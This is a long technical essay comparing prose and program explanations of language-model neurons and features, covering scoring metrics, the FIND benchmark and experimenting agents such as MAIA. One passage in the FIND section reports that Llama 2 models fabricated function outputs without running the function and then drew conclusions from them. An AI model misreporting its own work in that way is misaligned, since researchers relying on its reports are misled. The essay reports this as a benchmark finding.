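The correlation would barely change even if a random excerpt happened to contain "2001". If each of the ten excerpts has 64 tokens, "2000" appears once in each top excerpt, and "2001" appears once in a random one, the simulator marks six of the 640 tokens, five of them correctly, and the correlation is still 0.91. In Huang and colleagues' test, by contrast, half of the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001", so the precision would be 0.5.

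In the other half of the audit, the researchers tested whether the neurons do what their explanations suggest. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but set a neuron to the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran tests like this for common concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which together covered 27 percent of all explanations. They changed many neurons at once, starting with those that GPT-4 had matched most confidently to the concept.

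On most tasks, changing the neurons selected by their explanations worked no better than changing the same number of neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the one exception, and even there the simpler method of choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words worked far better. The explanations were evidently a poor guide to which neurons mattered. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as predicted. Even a perfect program for one neuron would have failed that test, so part of the problem is explaining neurons one at a time, whether in prose or in code.

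### The case against English

Some of the explanations are ambiguous, so it is unclear what to test. Huang and colleagues quote "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30 percent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be other Italian dishes, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. The explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" does not make clear whether 2003 is included.

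People use vague language successfully because they can ask each other what they meant, but OpenAI's method produces one sentence, and readers can't ask it for clarification. Researchers could train explainers to write in a restricted, more exact kind of English, but Huang and colleagues point out that readers would then need training to understand it, so they suggested a programming language instead. McCann (2026) describes a related problem in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*: one English explanation can describe many different features, so a researcher who has only the explanation can't tell which feature it is about.

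When a simulator's guesses are wrong, the explanation may be wrong, or the simulator may have misread a good one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found that simulation scores were higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The research group EleutherAI likewise reported in 2024 that an explanation's score changed with the size of the model that applied it. A low score therefore doesn't refute an explanation by itself, and a defender can always ask for a better simulator.

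A program removes the reader. These two functions are the two readings of the explanation about periods:

```python
def only_periods(token):
    return int(token.strip() == ".")

def any_ending(token):
    return int(token.strip() in {".", "?", "!"})
```

The two functions return different numbers for a question mark. If the neuron is inactive there, the second function is wrong. The explainer has to choose a reading before the test, so nobody can defend the function afterward by arguing that "specifically" was meant to exclude question marks.

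Programs also take much less compute to test, which may matter more in practice. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating one feature on 100 excerpts takes about 105,000 tokens of input to a language model. A short Python function can process 3,000 texts, enough to have a good chance of including "2001", in well under a second. The subject model still has to run on those texts to produce the real activations, but one run produces them for all of its neurons.

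Researchers had already begun to accept less expressive explanations to make this kind of test possible. *Neuron to Graph* turns a neuron's activating examples into a graph of token patterns that directly predicts its activations on new text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* adopts an improved version whose explanations are short token sequences with wildcards. These can express far less than English, but one can calculate their precision and recall. The paper leaves to future work a practical way of estimating the precision of English explanations.

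### What code leaves open

A program's predictions are fixed, but researchers still have to decide when a prediction has failed, such as when the program returns 4 and the neuron's activation is 3.1. No short program matches every activation of a neuron exactly, so requiring an exact match would reject them all. Researchers instead choose a threshold for firing, a measure of error and a passing score, and these choices can determine whether a program passes.

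The measure used to score an explanation can miss errors in code just as it can in prose. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures with the two checks described earlier, which delete labels from a correct explanation to make it too narrow or add labels to make it too broad. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version of the checks. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds.

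The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons. The last column comes from the experiment on neurons with known functions, and a value of 1 in that column means a perfect ranking.

| Measure | Fell when labels were deleted | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
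| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |

The first two rows use the same formula on different inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the most active 0.2 percent and 25 at random, much as OpenAI had done. With so many strongly activating inputs in the sample, correlation behaves more like recall and does not penalize explanations that are too broad. They think this is why explanations with very high simulation scores did so poorly in Huang and colleagues' audit. The bias comes from the sample, not from who reads the explanation, so a Python function scored on the same ten excerpts would benefit just as much, and the function for "2000 and 2001" would also score 0.91.

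Passing the checks is also a low bar. A drop of just over 0.001 counts as a fall, and the altered labels are wrong at random, whereas real explanations tend to be wrong in particular ways. However, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the second check with broader real concepts, such as "animal" for "dog", and got nearly identical results.

A larger random sample helps only up to a point. Most sparse-autoencoder features are active on less than 0.1 percent of text, and Paulo and colleagues note that random texts without the feature are too varied to show whether it responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. Testing this requires near misses, which are inputs that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature. For the "don't stop" neuron, "please stop" and "the next bus stop" are near misses, and both show that an explanation covering every "stop" is too broad.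 An explanation can also be too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a description that mentions "stop" only after "don't" when the feature also fires after "won't". Detecting this error requires an input that activates the feature but does not fit the description.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) automate the search for such sentences, using similarity to find close negative sentences. These falsify overly broad explanations more effectively, and the paper reports that using them exposes biases in existing methods. Paulo and colleagues suggest also taking near misses from text that activates a neighbouring feature, meaning one with a similar direction in the model's internal state. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for the opposite error by generating texts similar to those that activate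 a feature and checking whether it fires on them. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) inserts suspicious tokens into other text and has a language model look for counterexamples.

Test sets like these need care because they no longer reflect how often each input occurs. A program for "stop" might fail on most near misses, which means it has the rule wrong, and still be right on 99.99 percent of ordinary tokens, which means the mistake rarely matters on ordinary text. Generated inputs also introduce bias. Oikarinen and colleagues show that when only the inputs a generator was asked to produce are labelled positive, other inputs that contain the concept go unlabelled, and the score favours explanations that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting their near misses from real text.

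Even when a program clearly fails a test, the explainer can patch it. Removing "2001" from the set of years is a good repair because it leaves the correct rule. But the explainer can also add a line that returns 0 for the exact sentence the program got wrong, then another line for the next such sentence. Each version makes definite predictions and is refuted in turn, but the patching can continue indefinitely. The program becomes more like the second lookup table in *Neuron to Graph*, which stores every context it has seen and predicts nothing for new ones. Testing each version on fresh inputs catches this kind of patching, as does limiting the program's length. Prose explanations can be patched in the same way. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and revise the explanation based on the neuron's response, and such revisions can easily add "except" clauses.

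A program can also fail when the idea behind it is right, because the code may express the idea badly. Anthropic's hand-written test for DNA sequences often failed because of a space or a punctuation mark, while the feature it was testing had responded correctly. Those failures did not refute the hypothesis that the feature responds to DNA. Prose explanations raise a similar doubt, since the simulator may have applied them wrongly, but the doubt is easier to resolve with code because anyone can read it and find the line that mishandles spaces.

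Finally, better prediction doesn't guarantee that a feature is worth explaining. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts are left random rather than trained. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the subject model learned, and even a program that predicted the feature perfectly would not strengthen that evidence.

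### What prose does better

Prose explanations are cheap to write, which is the usual argument for them, but much more expensive to score. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations for a million features costs $200 with Llama 3.1 70B. Scoring them by detection, a simpler method in which a language model reads the explanation and says whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt, costs about $5,900 at 100 excerpts per feature, or 29 times as much. Simulation is more expensive still. By EleutherAI's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing costs $3,400 per million features and simulation $96,000, even with only five excerpts per feature. EleutherAI's pipeline, which uses cheaper scoring, would write and score explanations for 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. With code, writing is probably the larger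 expense, because a program is longer than a sentence and may need several attempts, while scoring it requires no language model.

Simpler scoring has also made prose explanations easier to test since 2023. Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and test it on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. In the first test, called detection, their explanations had a median accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random explanations, which is close to chance. In the second, called fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. Fuzzing agreed with human ratings slightly better than simulation did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.60) and cost less than a fifth as much. Both tests still depend on how a model interprets the explanation, and the inactive excerpts are still random, so neither test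 does much to catch a description that is slightly too broad.

The main difficulty for executable explanations is with features that respond to a meaning, which prose can simply name. One of Paulo and colleagues' features responds to descriptions of food, often of leftovers, and of people serving, storing or enjoying it. An explanation to that effect had an accuracy of 0.89 in both tests. A program would need a long list of foods and verbs, and would still mishandle phrases like "food for thought".

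Prose can also suggest a meaning where a spelling rule might be enough. Another feature in the same paper is active on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer" as something that separates or protects, and this explanation had a detection accuracy of 0.74. Given a wider range, it wrote a long sentence about zones, cushions, enthusiasts and a television programme, which raised the accuracy to 0.93. A one-line program that looked for the letters "buff" might well predict much of the same activity, and testing it on a few near misses such as "cushion" and "buffet" would show whether it was right.

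The 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues takes a middle course. It keeps the explanations in English but divides them into separate components, so that a feature with several meanings gets an entry for each, and refines them step by step in a tree. Ma and colleagues report that this improves the explanations. The format is close to the restricted English that Huang and colleagues had considered and set aside. A model still has to decide whether a sentence fits a component, but a counterexample can count against one component without counting against the others.

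## FIND: a benchmark of hidden functions with known code, 2023

FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) tests how well language models can explain functions whose code is known to the researchers. Schwettmann and colleagues built 2,275 functions in Python, hid the code, and asked language models to work out what each function did by running it. They could then compare the answers with the functions themselves. This comparison is impossible for a real neuron because nobody can look up the rule it follows, and an explanation can be wrong even if it matches the neuron's activations on every text tried so far.

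The best model FIND tested in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now use much harder hidden systems. For example, in *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild digital circuits from experiments on their pins. GPT-6-Astra fully succeeded in 12 of 36 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 14. GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but FIND's scoring rules are still worth examining in detail because the same set of explanations can look mostly right or mostly wrong depending on the rule.

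### How the functions are built

A thousand of the functions take a number and return a number. The basic ones include straight lines, sine waves, square roots and max(x, 0), which many networks use as the nonlinear step in their neurons. Their slopes, offsets and other settings are random. The researchers made many of these functions harder in four ways, to imitate difficulties others had found in real networks. The numbers in this table are invented, and abs(x) is the absolute value of x.

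| Complication | Example of a hidden function | What the explainer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | (2x + 3) + abs(x) | 12 at x = 3, and 0 at x = −3 |
| Noise | 2x + 3 + a random amount | 9.4 at x = 3, then 8.7 on a second try |
| Corrupted interval | abs(x), except between 10 and 20 | 9 at x = 9, 64 at x = 12, and 21 at x = 21 |
| Approximation | A small network trained to imitate abs(x) | 2.98 at x = 3 |

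Each complication affects about 15 percent of the numeric functions. A composition adds or multiplies two simple functions. With noise, the explainer has to run the same input several times to estimate the underlying value. Corruption replaces the function's values, either inside or outside a random interval, with numbers very close to the function's average. For example, abs(x) averages 64 over the range that the explainer may test, −128 to 128, so the corrupted part is nearly flat at 64. A finite interval is only 5 to 20 units long, so an explainer that tests every fiftieth number can easily miss it.

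For the approximations, the researchers trained a two-layer network on 10,000 points between −100 and 100. Just over a fifth of the range that the explainer may test lies outside that interval. A network of this kind usually continues in a straight line there, so its approximation of a sine wave would stop oscillating.

Another thousand functions take a string and return a string. About 30 percent are single operations, such as reversing the string, capitalising it, replacing one letter with another, or moving the last letter one place along the alphabet, which turns "abc" into "abd". The other 70 percent apply one operation to the result of another. For example, one function might reverse the string and then replace every "a" with "b", while another reverses it and then moves the last letter along. Both turn "apple" into "elppa" and then "elppb". To tell them apart, an explainer has to come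 up with an input like "banana" itself, for which the first function returns "bnbnbb" and the second returns "ananac".

The remaining 275 functions deal with the meanings of words. The researchers asked for these explanations only in prose, since a short program can hardly define what counts as related to birds. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model of the time, plays the part of each function by following a hidden instruction. In 140 cases the instruction is to answer 1 if a word relates to a certain concept and 0 if it does not. The function then returns

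output = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two answers. The output is graded, like a neuron's activation. For the concept "road transport" it was 0.98 for "car", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat". Sixty more functions respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants, to imitate neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

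The last 75 functions return facts. They consist of 25 relations, such as country to capital city, and two corrupted versions of each. One corrupted version of the capitals function returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and the other returns it for countries in South America.

The rule is only partly known for these word functions, because their code just sends a prompt to Vicuna, which handles some concepts better than others. On average, the concept functions returned 0.85 for words that people had listed as related and 0.08 for words from other concepts' lists. But the function for hiking averaged only 0.38 on its own words, and the one for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on unrelated words. An explainer could accurately describe what such a function does without naming the concept in the prompt. On the factual relations, Vicuna answered correctly 91.2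 percent of the time.

### Three ways to study a function

The simplest method of explaining a function imitates the one OpenAI used for neurons, in which the explainer sees a fixed set of examples and can't ask for more. FIND provides ten words, two related to the function and eight unrelated, with the function's output for each. The paper calls this method MILAN, after an earlier system for describing neurons in vision models.

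Alternatively, the explainer starts with no examples and uses a command to run the hidden function on any inputs it chooses until it is ready to write a description. Schwettmann and colleagues call such a system an automated interpretability agent. They also combined the two methods by giving an agent the ten examples before letting it experiment. They report results for all three methods only for the word functions. For numbers and strings, the explainers always chose their own inputs.

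GPT-4's session on road transport illustrates the procedure. It first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" got a high value. Its next list was mostly emotions, but also included "bicycle" and "airplane". It then tried other vehicles, including trains, buses, boats, motorcycles and helicopters, and concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is close, but the score of 0.13 for "train" should have suggested road vehicles in particular.

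GPT-4 ran 4.1 rounds of experiments per function on average, compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 1.4 for two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The Llama models often made up the outputs. Given the function for journalism, one of them reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car" without running the function, then concluded that it responded to physical objects.

### How FIND scores an answer

For numeric functions, FIND runs the explainer's program on inputs from −128 to 128 and counts it as correct if its normalized squared error is below 0.1. For string functions, it runs the program on ten test strings and checks whether each output matches the true one exactly.

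A prose description has to be read to be scored, so FIND uses "unit tests" in which a second language model reads the description and sees three pairs of inputs and outputs. One pair comes from the function that the explainer studied, and the other two come from randomly chosen functions of the same type. The model has to pick the pair that fits the description. For a concept function, it sees only three words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" when the concept is Greek mythology. Each function has ten tests, and guessing would get a third of them right.

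The researchers had also tried asking a model directly whether the explainer's description matched the true one. GPT-4 could do this, but it classed "transportation" and "road transportation" as descriptions of the same function. A unit test can distinguish them if it includes a word such as "boat".

The researchers trained a version of Vicuna to read the descriptions and take the unit tests. Given the true descriptions, it picked the right pair in 95.6 percent of tests for strings, 98.1 percent for concepts and 99.8 percent for relations. These figures may be slightly too high, because its training data included true descriptions of the same functions. But people who took the same tests on a sample of word functions largely agreed with it. For concepts, GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.71 with human readers and 0.66 with the model. For relations, they averaged 0.70 and 0.72. The researchers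 did not repeat this comparison for strings, where the prose scores are hardest to interpret.

These are GPT-4's results:

| Functions and format | Free experiment | Fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 33% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, code | 23% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, prose | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Concepts, prose | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations, prose | 78% | 74% | 92% |

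GPT-3.5 wrote correct programs for 12 percent of numeric functions and 13 percent of string functions. The Llama models did so for at most 1 percent, and their descriptions of string functions passed tests at the same rate as guessing.

The paper's main result is that its best agent failed to adequately describe 48 percent of the functions. It isn't obvious how to get this number from the table. Weighting GPT-4's results from free experiment by the number of functions of each type gives a failure rate of 68 percent if the string functions are scored on its programs, and 42 percent if they are scored on its descriptions.

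### Why prose scored so much higher than code

GPT-4 wrote its description and its program for a string function in the same answer, after the same experiments, so a difference in evidence can't explain the gap between 82 and 23 percent. Some of the gap may come from mistakes in turning a correct idea into Python, because GPT-4 could run only the hidden function and couldn't test its own program. But most of the gap probably comes from the scoring.

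Suppose the hidden function reverses a string and replaces "a" with "b", and the explainer notices only the reversal. Its description is "reverses the string", and a unit test might offer these three pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| apple | elppb |
| table | TABLE |
| chair | chais |

Only the first output resembles a reversed string, so the reader picks it and the description passes. The explainer's program would return "elppa" for the same input, which is wrong by one letter, so an exact comparison would give it no credit. The program would be right only on test strings that contain no "a".

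Guessing explains part of the high prose score, though not much. If the reader knows the answer in a share k of the tests and guesses in the rest, then

0.82 = k + (1 − k) / 3, so k = 0.73

and 73 percent is still more than three times the score for code. What matters more is that the wrong options come from other functions at random, so they are rarely near misses. If the pair "apple" and "elppa" had been one of the options, the reader would have chosen it, and the incomplete description would have failed. The random excerpts in OpenAI's simulation scoring had a similar weakness.

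The relation functions show the same problem. GPT-4 almost never discovered the corrupted part of a relation, yet its descriptions scored slightly higher on corrupted relations than on intact ones. Schwettmann and colleagues think this happened because vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions score too well on the unit tests. Only two of the ten tests use inputs from the corrupted part, and even those may be easy. If the description is "gives the capital of a country" and the options are "Peru, undefined", "ruby, red" and "Nile, Africa", a reader might well choose Peru because it is a country.

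The code score, by contrast, is too strict. The prompt asked GPT-4 for a simple description that explains most of the function's behaviour, and for code that approximates it, so GPT-4 may have followed the instructions well and still received no credit for an approximation. The 23 percent is therefore a fair estimate of how often it could reproduce a string function exactly. The 73 percent is closer to how often it understood enough to tell the function from two unrelated ones, so only the 23 percent supports the claim that it found the rule.

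Later work on hidden rules has also found that the choice of score matters. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for a model's descriptions and its predicted outputs. The two scores followed similar trends for simple list-processing programs as the rules became more complex, but diverged for formal languages and equations.

### A wrong program that passes

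Numeric scores are more lenient than exact matching, and one of the paper's own examples shows how lenient they can be. The hidden function is

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 tanh(2π(x − 5.7) / 5.9)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so f stays close to 9.7 for most negative inputs, falls steeply around x = 5.7, and stays close to 0.7 after that. GPT-4 tested the ends of the range, then a few points in between, and then every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs included 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7, which locate the drop quite precisely. GPT-4 nevertheless concluded that it lay between −6 and 0. Its program, slightly shortened, was:

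```python
def approximate_function(x):
    if x <= -6:
        return 9.7
    elif x <= 0:
        return 9.7 - 9.0 * ((x + 6) / 6) ** 2
    else:
        return 0.7
```

The program gets the two levels right but puts the drop in the wrong place. Its predictions are off by more than 7 everywhere between 0 and 5, while the function varies by only 9.

| x | Hidden function | GPT-4's program |
|---|---|---|
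| −6 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

We can use the paper's formula to check whether this is good enough to pass, though the calculation below is not from the paper. Both averages in the normalized error cover the same range, from −128 to 128, so we only need to integrate the squared differences and f² over that range and divide the first total by the second.

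Below −6 the differences are practically zero. From −6 to 0 the difference is 9((x + 6)/6)², and the integral of its square is 81 × 6/5 = 97.2. Above 0 the program returns 0.7 while the hidden function is still high. This part would contribute 81 × 5.7 = 461.7 if the function dropped abruptly at 5.7, but the drop is gradual, which lowers the contribution to 423.7. The squared differences total 97.2 + 423.7 = 520.9.

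For the denominator, an abrupt drop would give 9.7² × 133.7 + 0.7² × 122.3 = 12,639.8, and the gradual drop lowers this to 12,601.7. The result is

normalized error = 520.9 / 12,601.7 ≈ 0.041

The limit is 0.1, so the program passes with less than half the permitted error. Testing only on whole numbers gives almost the same result.

The function is nearly constant over most of the range, and the program is badly wrong on only about 10 of the 256 units. A program that dropped abruptly from 9.7 to 0.7 could have the drop anywhere between about −10 and 21 and still pass. That may be fine for someone who wants to know roughly what the function returns on a random input. But if this were a neuron, the position of the drop would probably be the main thing to explain, because it determines which inputs the neuron distinguishes.

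The error also depends on how far the function is from zero. A program that always returns 5.4, the average of f, has an error of 0.41 and fails. If the hidden function were 10 higher everywhere, so that it fell from 19.7 to 10.7, a program that always returned 15.4 would have an error of 0.078 and would pass, although it does not reproduce the drop. The error shrinks because the formula divides by the average of f², which grows when the function moves away from zero. Dividing by the variance of f instead would avoid the problem. Any constant program would then have an error of at least 1, and GPT-4's program would have an error of 0.101 and narrowly fail.

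The score can miss a corrupted interval entirely. For example, if the function is abs(x) with a corrupted stretch of 20 units, the longest that FIND uses for an interval with two ends, the one-line program `return abs(x)` has an error of at most about 0.05, wherever the interval is. The prompt also includes a request for the bounds of any unusual interval, but the 33 percent in the table is based only on the code.

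Other programs fail despite being nearly right. Suppose the hidden function is a sine wave that repeats every 10 units, and the explainer writes a program for a sine wave that repeats every 10.5. The two waves agree near zero but drift apart towards the ends of the range, which gives an error of about 2.3. A program that always returned 0 would have an error of only 1.

So the 33 percent includes some programs that miss an important detail and excludes some that have the right idea. The paper doesn't report how many of each, so it's hard to say whether the true figure should be higher or lower. It would make sense for researchers using the benchmark today to report several scores for each program, including one based on tests at the places where the function changes.

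### What the starting examples add

On the concept functions, GPT-4 did much better when given ten fixed examples (89 percent) than when it experimented freely (56 percent). Co-lead author Tamar Rott Shaham says in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where most of the team worked, that the agents' first guesses may hold them back. Agents tend to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". None of these activates a function for spiders or for the *New York Times*, so the agent gets no high output to follow up.

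As a rough estimate, suppose that one common word in 100 activates a function and that GPT-4 tries 30 words over its four rounds. The chance that none of them activates it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. Including two related words among the ten starting examples removes this problem.

The results only partly support the claim, made in the paper's introduction and repeated by MIT CSAIL, that agents outperform non-interactive methods. On concepts, all four models did worse when they experimented without starting examples than when they saw fixed examples. On relations, GPT-4 did slightly better by experimenting (78 percent against 74), while GPT-3.5 did much worse (37 against 64). The agents do have an advantage when they also get the starting examples. GPT-4 then reached 92 percent on relations, although it stayed at 89 percent on concepts.

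The difference may arise because two related words are often enough to reveal a concept, whereas two facts can fit several relations. If the function returns "Portuguese" for Brazil, it might be giving the official language or the most widely spoken one, and only a well-chosen question would show which.

For a real neuron, the excerpts that activate it most, like those in OpenAI's prompts, could serve as starting examples. The FIND results suggest using them to identify the general category of things that activate the neuron, then running experiments to find the limits of that category. FIND's starting words were easier to use than such excerpts, though, because people had written them for each concept. Excerpts from a corpus contain many other words, and it may not be clear which ones matter.

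### From isolated functions to real networks

Schwettmann and colleagues present FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for explaining networks automatically. In their view, the ultimate test is whether a method produces useful insights about real models, which FIND doesn't measure. Failure on the benchmark is therefore more informative than success. If an explainer can't recover two string operations even when it can run the function any number of times, there is little reason to trust its account of a neuron.

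That argument is stronger for some functions than for others. Because language models don't directly see letters, a model might be bad at reversing strings and still be good at recognising that a neuron responds to medical terms. Its failure on strings would matter for components that depend on spelling, but much less for the rest. The concept functions are closer to what most research on neurons is about, but FIND has no code score for them.

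Even the concept functions are simpler than neurons in language models. They take a single word or short phrase, while a neuron's activation on a token can depend on all the text before it. An explainer that could test only single words would miss, for instance, that the "days of the week" neuron also fires on "Google" when it follows "on".

FIND's functions also have short definitions, apart from the approximations and whatever Vicuna adds, so when GPT-4 fails to explain one, the researchers know that a short description existed. A real neuron may have no short description, and then even an excellent explainer would return a poor program. A researcher who sees only the low score can't tell whether this happened or the explainer missed a simple rule. FIND can give some idea of how often an explainer misses simple rules, but it can't show how many neurons follow one.

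The benchmark also treats every function as a black box, so the explainer sees only inputs and outputs. The authors point out that most interpretability research looks inside the network, and they hoped to add functions whose separate steps an explainer could inspect. Seeing the steps matters because one component often makes sense only together with others. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues use a small transformer that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "c", "x", "a" it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Someone who saw only the transformer's inputs and outputs could write a correct program for the fraction without learning about these two steps.

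FIND does offer a definite answer to compare an explanation with, which is hard to get from a real model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with FIND, tried using published explanations by human experts instead. Experts had described one attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when the team checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that disagrees with the published description of such a head may well be right.

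Haklay and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could list the components of one well-known circuit and their roles from memory, so a high score on that circuit might partly reflect recall. FIND largely avoided this problem in 2023 because its functions were randomly generated and could not have been in any model's training data. The FIND researchers then released the code for all the functions, so the answers may be in the training data of newer models. The released software can generate new numeric and string functions, which would be better for testing current models.

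## Agents that experiment before they explain, 2024 to 2026

On the FIND benchmark, GPT-4 explained concepts less well when it chose every input itself than when it saw ten prepared examples. Most later systems show a language model the inputs that activate a component most, then let it run its own experiments. The experiments help some agents a lot and others not at all, depending on the model, the task and how the explanations are scored. Several agents write code while they investigate, but those that explain parts of neural networks still give their explanations in English.

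### MAIA's Python experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which explains single neurons in vision models. It combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, with a small library of Python functions. One function runs images through the neuron and returns its activations. Others find the 15 images in a collection that activate the neuron most, generate a new image from a written prompt, or edit an existing one. MAIA writes a short program that calls these functions, then looks at the results before writing the next one.

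For a neuron that seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA might generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, then replace the tie with a plain shirt. If the activation falls only when the tie is gone, the neuron is responding to the tie rather than the wearer. MAIA gives its final answer in prose, and the programs remain only as a record of the experiments.

The researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons as test cases with known answers, like those in FIND. Each contains an image-recognition system that looks for a concept named in words and returns its confidence as the activation. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to a concept only when a second one is present, such as a dog with a leash.

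Human judges read the true label and two descriptions, then chose the description that was closer to the label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, which describes a fixed set of images in one pass, in 73 percent of trials. They preferred MAIA's to those of human experts using the same tools in 53 percent, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83 percent. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the three comparisons don't all cover the same neurons.

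As in FIND's unit tests, an incomplete description can win if the alternatives are less accurate. "Dogs" is closer to the dog-and-leash neuron than "animals outdoors" is, but it omits the leash. A program that returned the dog detector's confidence only when a leash was present would have been easy to check against the synthetic neuron on the same images.

With some of its tools removed, MAIA did worse, whether it could only look at existing images or only generate new ones. It did best when it began with the real images that produced the strongest activations and then tested its ideas on generated images, which fits the FIND results. A better image generator also helped, so some of the errors came from the tools rather than MAIA's reasoning. But MAIA still needed supervision, because it tended to look for confirming evidence and to draw conclusions from a few images.

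MAIA's judgements proved useful in one practical test. The researchers trained a network to recognise dog breeds from computer-generated images in which each breed usually appeared against one particular background, then changed the backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dog regardless of background. A classifier that used only those 22 was right on 83.7 percent of the new images, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network and 70.5 percent for a classifier that used 22 neurons chosen at random.

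### Hidden programs, languages and circuits

Geng and colleagues separated the value of choosing an experiment from the value of having more data, which the MAIA study doesn't do. They used GPT-4o and three kinds of black box: 100 short programs that process lists, 46 formal languages, and an equation that determines which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers. When GPT-4o received only random examples, its explanations stopped improving after about ten. Bayesian algorithms, which weigh many candidate rules by how well they fit the data, kept improving up to 100 examples.

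GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of black box when it followed ten starting examples with up to 50 queries of its own. It did worse when it was given the same queries and answers as ready-made data than when it had chosen the queries itself. Llama 3.3 70B also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. Part of the benefit therefore comes from testing an idea the model already has. Queries did not help on a fourth kind of black box, a board game with an unknown winning condition.

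The researchers read 20 bad failures of each kind, all from the runs without queries. For the list programs, 17 of the 20 were rules that were too complicated. For the equation, 16 were cases in which GPT-4o had made too little use of the data. One hidden program simply returned the third item of a list. GPT-4o's version sorted the list first and then returned the third item. The very first example rules this out:

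| Input | True output | Output of GPT-4o's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 | 5 | 51 |

Running GPT-4o's rule on the examples in its prompt would have revealed the mistake. But one of the paper's results seems to be evidence against using code here. On list programs, GPT-4o scored 50.8 out of 100 when it could analyse the data freely between queries, 43.4 when it wrote down no reasoning, and 19.2 when it had to state its current hypothesis as a Python program. On the equation, it scored slightly higher with Python than with the other formats, at 39.9.

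I would be wrong to read the 19.2 as a test of executable explanations.

GPT-4o could only query the black box, check a predicted output or stop. It had the extra work of writing programs but couldn't run them to find bugs. The scoring didn't run any code either. For list programs, a language model graded the final answer, with half the marks for correctness and half for simplicity. In the alternative "functional" scoring, GPT-4o predicted outputs directly from the examples, which it could do without being able to state the rule.

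Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, also score predictions. Their Oracle benchmark has 96 black boxes of six kinds: algorithms, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and game opponents. A model gets 10 or 20 turns to experiment, and for most kinds of box it then predicts the outputs for new inputs. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 19 models tested, all released by 2025. Its accuracy was above 70 percent on most easy boxes and about 40 percent on most hard ones.

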